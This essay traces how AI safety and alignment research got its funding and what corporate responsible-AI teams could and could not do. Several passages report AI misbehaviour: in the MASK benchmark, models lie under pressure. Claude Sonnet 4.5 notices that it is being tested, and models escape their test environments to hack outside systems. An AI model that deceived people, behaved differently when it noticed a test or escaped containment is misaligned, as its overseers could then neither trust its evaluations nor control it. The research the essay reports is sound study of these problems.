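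Meanwhile the NSF has continued to act against grants. In April 2026 it suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, two of which it had already terminated in 2025, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers say they never received any. Grant Witness (2026), which runs a database of cancelled grants and opposes the cuts, infers from the timing and the variety of subjects that the suspensions are retaliation for the university's success in court. It also recorded a new termination in May that seemed to target diversity research again.

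In Farella Braun + Martel's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the researchers' own lawyers distinguish between an agency's freedom to choose what it funds in future and its power to cancel a grant because of the views in it. An agency that dislikes research on algorithmic fairness can stop issuing calls for it, which leaves researchers with no grant to defend. The NSF has also been returning new proposals that do not match its priorities, sometimes after reviewers had assessed them.

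Sixteen states challenged the priorities statement in 2025, but a judge refused to block it on 1 August and they dropped the case that month, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NSF Funding* (2025). A suit by physics teachers and other groups continues. In March 2026 the judge in that case let them pursue claims about some 1,600 terminated grants and a freeze on new ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026).

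## How "AI safety" and "alignment" attracted research money

Private donors paid for research on AI safety, in the narrow sense, years before most governments did. Over the same period, researchers changed the name of their problem from "friendly AI" to "the control problem", then to "value alignment" and finally to "alignment". Each change made the work acceptable to more people. By the mid-2020s, "alignment" covered both preventing human extinction and training commercial chatbots.

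### From friendly AI to alignment

Concern about the danger of machines predates the terms "AI safety" and "alignment". In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine" in an essay that Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes as an early statement of the danger. He advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

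In 2001 Yudkowsky called the goal "friendly AI", meaning a machine with benevolent aims that it keeps while improving itself. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit funded by private donations and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The standard was high, because the machine had to be good for humanity and not merely obedient. The name also sounded like science fiction, which probably made universities less receptive.

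Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "the control problem" better known. Bostrom compared the makers of a superintelligent machine to someone who hires an agent and cannot fully check the agent's work, a familiar problem in economics. The makers could limit what the machine can do, for instance by keeping it off the internet, or they could shape its goals. Friendly AI had mostly been about the machine's goals, so the new name opened the field to people who knew about computer security or incentives. It also set a lower moral standard, because a dictator with perfect control over a superintelligence would have solved the control problem without building a friendly AI.

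"Value alignment" came into use through Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who wrote in 2014 that the field should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Yudkowsky's institute began using the word "aligning" at about the same time. In 2016 Russell and three colleagues turned the idea into a mathematical game between a person and a robot. Both score points according to the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to learn them by watching. If the person moves a vase out of the robot's path, the robot can infer that the vase matters. Many machine learning researchers worked on this problem without believing in superintelligence. But the game includes only one person, and "human values" are harder to define when people disagree.

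OpenAI's large language model GPT-3, released in 2020, continued whatever text it received. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI described such models as "not aligned with their users". The company hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. It then trained a second program to predict the rankings, and adjusted the model to give answers that the program predicted would rank highly. The contractors preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's, even when the new model was over 100 times smaller. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way later that year, and "alignment" became the name for this stage of product development.

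Using "alignment" to cover chatbot behavior drew in companies with chatbots and gave researchers something they could measure. Yudkowsky complained that the word no longer referred to the danger it was meant for, and half-jokingly proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead. In 2023 OpenAI named its team working on that danger "Superalignment", presumably because "alignment" no longer distinguished that work from improving chatbots. People who share Yudkowsky's view fear that a company can make its chatbot polite and claim progress on preventing catastrophe.

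AI ethics researchers complain instead about whose values and interests the training represents. OpenAI's training partly represented the values of 40 contractors and the managers who instructed them. Engineers reply with what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but doesn't specify how to change a model. The two complaints are compatible, since a ranking by contractors is weak evidence about how a much more capable system would behave and also settles moral questions that the public never discussed.

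### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce extreme risks from technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Afterwards Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. In its first call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI offered about $6 million for work on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" and excluded work on "the standard goal of making AI more capable". FLI wrote that a good candidate for its money would generally not be a good candidate for the National Science Foundation, the US military's research agency or a company laboratory.

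The text contains neither "AI safety" nor "alignment". FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly exceeded its abilities at the time, but its sample topics included privacy, unemployment, legal liability and a ban on autonomous weapons. Many of these topics would now count as AI ethics, but in 2015 a privacy lawyer and a person worried about superintelligence could apply to the same fund. FLI expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education.

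Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced that FLI had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals and planned to give them about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, a new American funder, provided $1,186,000 of this. A press release, Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), presented the work as a new branch of AI research. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, named that branch in *Future of Life Institute grant*, which called the programme an important step for "the nascent field of AI safety research". The donors evidently thought they were funding a new field as well as individual projects.

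### Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the largest funder of this field. It mostly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. For years it filed the grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", a heading that specified a danger but not a type of research. These grants included about $5.6 million to Russell's new centre at Berkeley in 2016 and $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which had not yet become a company. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start CSET, a national security think tank at Georgetown that later studied governments' vocabulary of trust.

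The joint programme with the NSF had a much tighter definition. The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Applicants had to say in plain English what they meant by safety, prove or measure it, and state the conditions under which it held. Only American institutions could apply, and the NSF listed four kinds of work as out of scope:

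- applying existing machine learning methods without dealing with safety characteristics such as rare, extreme failures;
- research on learning systems that does not focus on their safety at the same time;
- making a system safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy;
- securing systems against adversaries.

The last item excluded much of what is now called AI security. The NSF did not exclude fairness, but it did not list it among its examples of safety, although it named criminal justice as one of the intended settings. A team studying a sentencing program would have found it easier to propose research on the program's rare failures than on its treatment of Black defendants.

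In its description of the programme, the NSF asks for work on systems that make the mistake of "competently achieving unintended objectives". This is the alignment problem in language that an aerospace engineer could accept, without the word "alignment" or any mention of superintelligence. A post on LessWrong, a web forum where many safety researchers write, says that the call followed "a year of negotiation" (*USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*), which fits Rip and Voß's account of how umbrella terms form. The first awards came to $10.9 million (*NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*).

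### The UK Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. The UK government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, defines alignment as developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours", but does not specify whose goals "our" refers to.

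Applicants had to address one of two problems set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security" even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try to. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute's advertisement for the fund on a forum for alignment researchers, called the first problem "AI control". Bostrom had used "control" more broadly, but here it meant precautions against a machine whose goals may be bad.

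In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute accepted research on data privacy, or on the security of software and hardware, only "if linked to AI safety and security risks". It welcomed policy studies that fitted its priorities, but would not pay for lobbying, staff training or equipment meant to outlast the project. A team that wanted to study discrimination by chatbots would have had to explain how discrimination endangers collective security. A team could make that case, but applicants may have to redescribe their work in this way to fit a title.

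In the *Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute invited people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, but it told them in the question-and-answer document that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages about £450,000 a project. One grant went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists known for their work on how rules and information shape behaviour. They and their colleagues will use those methods to study AI systems, including the effects of making a system deliberately forget. The project does more than relabel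 existing work, because it applies established methods to a new problem, but it isn't a new line of theory.

Another winning team, at Stanford, is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict and steer. It will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. FLI had excluded work on making AI more capable, and the NSF had excluded safety gains that were mainly a by-product of better performance. The British guidance has neither restriction. The Stanford project might have qualified under the older rules too, since its stated purpose is predictability. But now that "alignment" is part of product development, it is harder to distinguish making a model safer from making it better.

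Ministers presented the fund as a way to increase AI use. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "Trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption." The Brussels expert group had used the same argument for "trustworthy AI" in 2018. The UK government's launch announcement quoted the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time". In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. By August the institute had written on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

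### Larger sums in 2025 and 2026

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is one of the Alignment Project's partners. In February 2025 it had announced $10 million of its own for 27 projects under the title "AI Safety Science". That month Open Philanthropy also opened a call for technical AI safety research in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million within five months. Because the call was for "technical" research, law and policy projects had to seek funding elsewhere.

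Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is about as much as all 60 Alignment Project grants together, at the exchange rate Transformer used for the British launch.

Larger figures are in circulation, but they are not comparable. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", without saying how much would go to each or by when. Stan writes of a further $40 billion a year that depends on two stock market listings. Much of this would presumably come from people who own shares in AI companies and intend to give money away. The $40 billion is a forecast based on share prices and expected donations, and nobody has yet awarded a grant from it.

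### A community with its own funders

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) attributes the field's growth to how its members recruit, pay and persuade each other. The paper calls the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The community's ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great weight to future generations) and the study of human extinction. The paper examines the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

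One account describes a hypothetical computer science student who wants to work on the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on online forums, takes career advice there and gets a job building language models at a company, while spending evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. At each step, the people who define the problem also offer the next opportunity, so recruitment and research reinforce each other.

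The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped this up in 2022 by financing the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to many organisations and individuals in the community until his exchange went bankrupt that November. The fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of the danger from AI. The prizes probably both centred the field's attention on the funder's own beliefs and showed an unusual willingness to pay critics.

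*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) took its AI ethics papers from two academic conferences. For safety, which had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, the study had to add preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Three of the Alignment Project's advisers also have ties to organisations involved in the programme. One is the chief executive of Redwood, whose list of research problems the institute recommends to applicants. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant, and Zico Kolter is on the board of OpenAI, a donor. These ties suggest that a fairly small circle decides what good alignment research looks like. They are not evidence of favouritism, since the institute said that it would take conflicts of interest into account and that a panel independent of the staff who helped applicants would assess the final proposals.

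One reply is that all this is normal, because a new field is small, its members know each other, and someone has to pay them. The origin of a claim also doesn't show that it is false. The soundness of an argument about loss of control doesn't depend on whether it appears on a web forum or in a journal. Ahmed and colleagues mostly avoid dismissing claims because of their origin, since they conclude that one needs to understand the culture to evaluate its claims. Their study appeared in a journal issue about the power of AI's wealthy backers, which Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* discusses. Some critics have since used the study to support stronger conclusions.

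A stronger reply is that the money paid for research that other funders would not support. FLI said in 2015 that it wanted to fund work that would "otherwise go unperformed" because it was too long-term, speculative or unfashionable for the usual sources. The record mostly supports this for the early years. The NSF opened its programme eight years later, and a quarter of the money came from outside the agency. The British institute still asks applicants to its smaller Challenge Fund, described in *Grants*, for research that would not happen without it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* accepts that building institutions outside the universities freed the field from academic baggage, but suggests that the field may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

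The gap argument is weaker for the 2020s. AI companies now pay for alignment research because they need it for their products. The 800 applications for 60 grants show that many researchers wanted the money, but they don't show how many had been unable to do the work without it. But the British institute said in its forum post that it had chosen areas that the safety community "currently underrates". If so, the private funders who built the field had left gaps in it.

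Other critics accept that there was a gap but object to its boundaries. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that money and political influence have moved attention from harms people already suffer to existential risks. They find that safety's share of papers at ten leading conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Funding probably contributed, but ChatGPT's release in the middle of that period would have drawn researchers to the subject anyway. De and colleagues (2026) describe safety as a "strategic discourse" that organisations with resources can steer. This is not unique to safety, since AI ethics has had rich sponsors too, including Amazon, which partnered with the NSF on fairness.

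Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety. A funder that applied this definition literally would have to let a study of biased hiring software compete for the same money as one on loss of control. No call for proposals since 2015 has been that open, and the Future of Life Institute's came close only because the institute avoided the word "safety".

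### How the sums compare

The table sets these programmes beside some with other titles. Amounts are in the currency of the announcement.

| Word in the title or call | Programme | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, beneficial | FLI grants, 2015 | about $7 million | Musk, Open Philanthropy |
| Safe | NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023–2024 | $20 million offered | US government, Open Philanthropy |
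| Safety | Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | Private foundation |
| Safety | Open Philanthropy technical call, 2025 | about $40 million planned | Private foundation |
| Alignment | UK Alignment Project, 2025–2026 | £27 million | Governments, companies, philanthropists |
| Fairness | NSF and Amazon programme, from 2019 | up to $20 million | US government, Amazon |
| Trustworthy | Horizon Europe topic on robustness, energy efficiency and transparency, 2021 | €36 million | EU |
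| Trustworthy | Horizon Europe topic on efficient AI, 2023 | €35 million | EU |
| Responsible | BRAID, 2022–2028 | £15.9 million | UK government |

Some rows show ceilings or plans, while others show awards. Partners in the Alignment Project could contribute computing time or venture capital as well as cash, so universities may not be able to spend all of the £27 million on salaries. The rows also cover different periods, since BRAID lasts six years and Open Philanthropy's call lasted a few months.

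The labels also overlap. A method for keeping a self-driving car reliable in unfamiliar weather could have qualified as "safe" at the NSF and as "trustworthy" in Brussels. The labels don't separate private from public money either, since governments contributed to two of the safety and alignment programmes and Amazon contributed to the one on fairness. Adding up the rows by label would therefore produce misleadingly precise totals. Adding Open Philanthropy's own total to the programmes would count some of its money twice.

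Funding totals may omit the largest amounts, because companies don't publish comparable figures for what they spend on aligning their own models. A law professor who studies discriminatory algorithms on an ordinary salary or a general research grant isn't counted under any label, and neither is an engineer who tests medical software.

Programmes under most of the names in the table have been worth some tens of millions, so no particular word was needed to get money on that scale. The closest comparison is between the two NSF programmes, which each had an outside partner sharing the cost and offered about $20 million for "fairness" and $20 million for "safe" systems. But the table isn't enough to determine whether safety has received more than ethics overall. That would require reading the individual grants and classifying them by what the researchers did, not by their titles.

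## What responsible AI teams and safety teams could do inside companies

Companies have used "responsible AI" and "safety" to name both teams and research. A team's power to prevent harm depends on whom it reports to, what it measures and whether it can delay a release. Budget cuts also show which work executives think they can do without.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an ethical AI team in Google's research division, under the company's head of AI, Jeff Dean. The team published research on problems such as bias but had no formal say over products. In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. They warned that such models absorb prejudice from internet text and that readers mistake fluent sentences for understanding. Managers told Gebru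 to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Dean said the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google fired Mitchell the following February, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. But it put its work on responsible AI under a single vice president, and in May 2021 it promised to double the number of researchers to 200. Google was evidently willing to pay for research it called responsible AI. The dispute was over whether its researchers could publish criticism of a technology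 that mattered to the business.

A separate Google group, Responsible Innovation, reviewed products before release. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two of its reviewers had recommended against launching the chatbot Bard, and that their director, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation from their report. Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the report and listed further risks. Google launched Bard in March 2023, calling it an experiment, and broke up the group in early 2024.

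Microsoft's ethics and society team worked more closely with product designers. It had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the ethics and society team showed designers how to apply them. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told them that the company's leaders wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed", according to a recording of the meeting. He refused a request to reconsider but said the team was "evolving", because product teams would take over more of its work. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team, during layoffs of 10,000 people.

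One of the team's last memos concerned Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team found that users could imitate a living artist by typing little more than a name, and proposed blocking such requests. A team that can only advise has to give managers reasons they already care about, and this one argued largely in terms of bad publicity and damage to Microsoft's brand. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking these requests, while Microsoft says it changed the tool in response to the memo.

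Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, and there is evidence that its Office of Responsible AI had real power. In June 2022, under a new company standard, Microsoft began withdrawing software that was supposed to infer people's emotions, age and sex from their faces. Product teams had to follow the standard, whereas the ethics and society team could only make suggestions.

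Meta's Responsible AI team mostly worked on bias. Its main tool, Fairness Flow, compares a model's accuracy across groups of people. In a 2021 investigation for MIT Technology Review, Karen Hao reported that product teams did not have to use the tool. Hao also argued that focusing on bias suited the company because it kept the team away from misinformation and polarisation, problems whose remedies might make people use Facebook less. In 2022 Meta moved the team from its AI division to a social impact group. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up the team, sending most members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said Meta would continue to invest in "safe and responsible AI development".

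### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new Superalignment team four years to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board. None of the three responsible AI teams had a leader that senior. OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years.

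The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, since people would be the weak supervisors of a superhuman system. The team trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an adjustment to the training method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. A result like this is useful for planning, but OpenAI could not use it to decide whether to release its next product.

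Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the members more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing six people, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to the promised 20%. The promise was hard to check because OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the share. A fifth of its 2023 computing power also became a much smaller part of the total as the company grew.

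| Team | Place in the company | What it studied | Power over releases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ethical AI | Research division | Harms of AI models | None | Both leaders out by February 2021; Google reorganised the team |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | AI product division | Likely harms of planned products | Advice | About 30 people, then 7, then none by March 2023 |
| Meta, Responsible AI | AI division, later social impact | Differences in accuracy between groups | Advice | Members dispersed in November 2023 |
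| OpenAI, Superalignment | Research, co-led by the chief scientist | Control of future AI | None | Dissolved in May 2024 |

Microsoft and OpenAI said they were moving the work closer to other teams, and Meta's reorganisation followed the same pattern. This is reasonable, because someone who sits with the engineers can change a design before it is finished. But that person usually reports to a manager who wants the product to ship. The safety label brought Superalignment a more senior leader and a larger promise, but little protection when it competed with products for resources. These cases probably make such teams look more fragile than they are, because a team that keeps its budget rarely makes the news.

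### Who can delay a release

Other parts of OpenAI were more involved in releases. The company says it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases, but in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this to the New York Times and later confirmed it. The Washington Post reported that in 2024 OpenAI's testers had about a week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, and that the company sent out launch party invitations before they finished. OpenAI said the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

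The clearest formal power belongs to a committee of OpenAI's board. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. He left that September, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had OpenAI keep this authority in place when it restructured in October 2025. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release, so outsiders cannot judge how effective this power is. Warnings from below board level may still have little effect. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

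### Frontier safety frameworks

Since 2023, AI companies have also set rules for themselves in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability, decides how it will test for it, and states which protections must be in place once a model has it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies each promised to publish one.

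Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Under its framework, the company therefore released the model with filters to block such help and stronger protection against theft of the model. A threshold can delay a release if the safeguards are not ready, but it doesn't normally prevent one.

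Silva and Oduro find that the frameworks have three dangers in common: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a developer could find that its model systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment and its framework would not require it to act. The two exceptions are NVIDIA and Cohere, a Canadian developer. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's includes discriminatory results under harm from ordinary, non-malicious use.

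The narrower list has the same practical rationale as the EU's Code of Practice. Discrimination doesn't depend on advanced capabilities, so a capability threshold doesn't suit it. But NVIDIA's approach shows that a company can avoid this problem by using a review as the trigger instead of a capability. Most large developers test for social bias and publish some of the results, but they don't treat a bad result as a reason they must delay a release.

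Companies can also change which risks they track and what they promise to do about them. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying its other policies would deal with it. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that stopping alone would not help if others went ahead. Laws now limit this freedom somewhat. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, from much the same three dangers. The risks companies chose to track have therefore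 become part of a legal duty, much as they did in the EU's Code of Practice.

### How companies write about safety

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic present safety to the public. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust", "responsibility" and "safety", and took the top 25 results from each site. By July 2025 they had 75 documents, mostly company announcements and opinion pieces. They used critical discourse analysis, a method of interpreting how language supports somebody's authority. Two of them developed a list of codes for content and style, and one then applied it to all the documents.

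De and colleagues' main finding is that the companies describe safety as a duty they share with users, governments and civil society, but rarely say who should face consequences when something goes wrong. The companies welcome regulation in principle but ask for little of it. Anthropic wants rules to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google advises governments to be cautious about legal liability. They also describe safety as a process that cannot be finished before release, because nobody can predict every use. De and colleagues think this excuses failures in advance, and that comparisons with nuclear power and aviation make the companies look like natural guardians of a dangerous technology.

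OpenAI's promise of computing power fits the first finding well, since it was a public commitment that outsiders could not check. The second finding is less damaging. Laboratory tests do miss some problems, and a company that claimed otherwise would deserve more suspicion. Aviation is also an awkward comparison for anyone who wants light regulation, because government agencies certify aircraft and can ground them.

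The study has some limits. Search rankings determined the sample, and many of the Google quotations, including the one on liability, come from a single paper from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The search terms covered "responsibility" and "trust" as well as "safety", so the results describe how these companies write about preventing harm in general. They can't show whether companies that say "safety" promise different things from companies that say "responsible AI".

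### Safetywashing

In safetywashing, the counterpart of ethics washing, a company presents other work, such as making its models more capable, as progress on safety. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities devised a test for one version of it. They checked whether scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests that companies cite, rise simply because models become more capable overall.

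They began with the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. A statistical method called principal component analysis combined these into a single capability score, which explained about 75% of the differences between models. They then compared the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order, zero would mean no relationship, and −100% would mean the reverse order. The results varied a lot:

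- The correlation was around 80% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for MT-Bench, a test of conversation that developers used to measure alignment.
- It was weakly negative for BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes.
- It was about −50% for MACHIAVELLI, which counts harmful actions in text-based games.
- It was almost −90% for WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons. More capable models know more of it, so they are less safe in this respect.

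A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. But if a company would have got the same score by training a larger model, the score isn't evidence that its safety team achieved something, and a funder has less reason to pay for that improvement separately. By this test, some popular measures of alignment were easier to safetywash than a standard measure of bias from AI ethics. The correlations don't establish causes, though. The companies with the most capable models often have the largest safety teams, so some of the correlation may reflect real safety work.

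The same group followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a test designed to separate honesty from knowledge. Researchers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to say something else, such as a request to write publicity for a company with something to hide. A false answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief. Across 30 models, larger ones had more factual knowledge but were not more honest, and many that did well on truthfulness tests lied readily under pressure. It is therefore possible to build a safety test that models do not pass simply by becoming more capable.

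Another problem, that models can recognise when they are being tested, has since become more serious. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model wrote in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester that it seemed to be in a test. A good score may therefore show only that the model can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Ren's method would not detect this directly, because it compares scores with other scores, not with behaviour in use.

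### Andrew Ng's case for "responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team and teaches popular online courses on AI, would rather drop the word "safety". Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, argues that the word suggests the technology itself is dangerous. Ng compares AI to a laptop, another general-purpose technology that people can use well or badly, and notes that nobody talks about "laptop safety". He would instead ask whether a particular application is harmful, such as fake pornography of real people or an unreliable medical diagnosis. "Responsible AI" puts the duty on those who build and use the application. Ng also thinks the British AI Safety Summit of 2023 slowed European development by wasting time on science fiction, but he offers no evidence for this.

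Ng concedes that for some products, construction matters as well as use, since a badly built aeroplane may crash even with a skilled pilot. An AI model can resemble the aeroplane more than the laptop, because training gives it abilities and tendencies before anyone builds an application with it. The test escapes that led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic support this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases involving Claude models and a testing incident at Meta. No customer had misused an application in these cases.

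The risk came from both the model and the way people had connected it. A laptop doesn't break into other companies by itself, even if its owner is careless. But a model with no way out of its test environment could not have entered anybody's systems, so Ng would be partly right to answer that the companies had set up their tests badly.

His own examples do depend mostly on use, and a company needs people who look at applications, but his proposal would leave nobody responsible for the model itself. The teams' history also doesn't fit his distinction. Gebru's team worked under the name of ethics, but the paper over which she lost her job at Google was about risks in the underlying models.

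### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The title sounds narrower than it is, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has four layers:

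1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and their alignment, during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The first layer covers AI safety in the narrow sense, combined with AI security. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord as calling for controls "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and for models that do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". Discrimination, privacy and misinformation are not listed. The words "areas like" leave room for other subjects, but a company can honour the accord without adding any. The accord Nvidia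 signed is therefore narrower than the company's own framework.

The companies set deadlines at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Each must also announce by then how it will introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

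For companies that already have safety teams, the first deadline may change little. The auditor and the board committee could matter more, since neither reports to a product manager. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start". The four layers do not set a minimum budget or staff for the internal team or give it the power to delay a release, so a company could meet the December deadline with a team no stronger than the seven-person one that remained at Microsoft in 2022.

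## AI safety institutes and what changed when they were renamed

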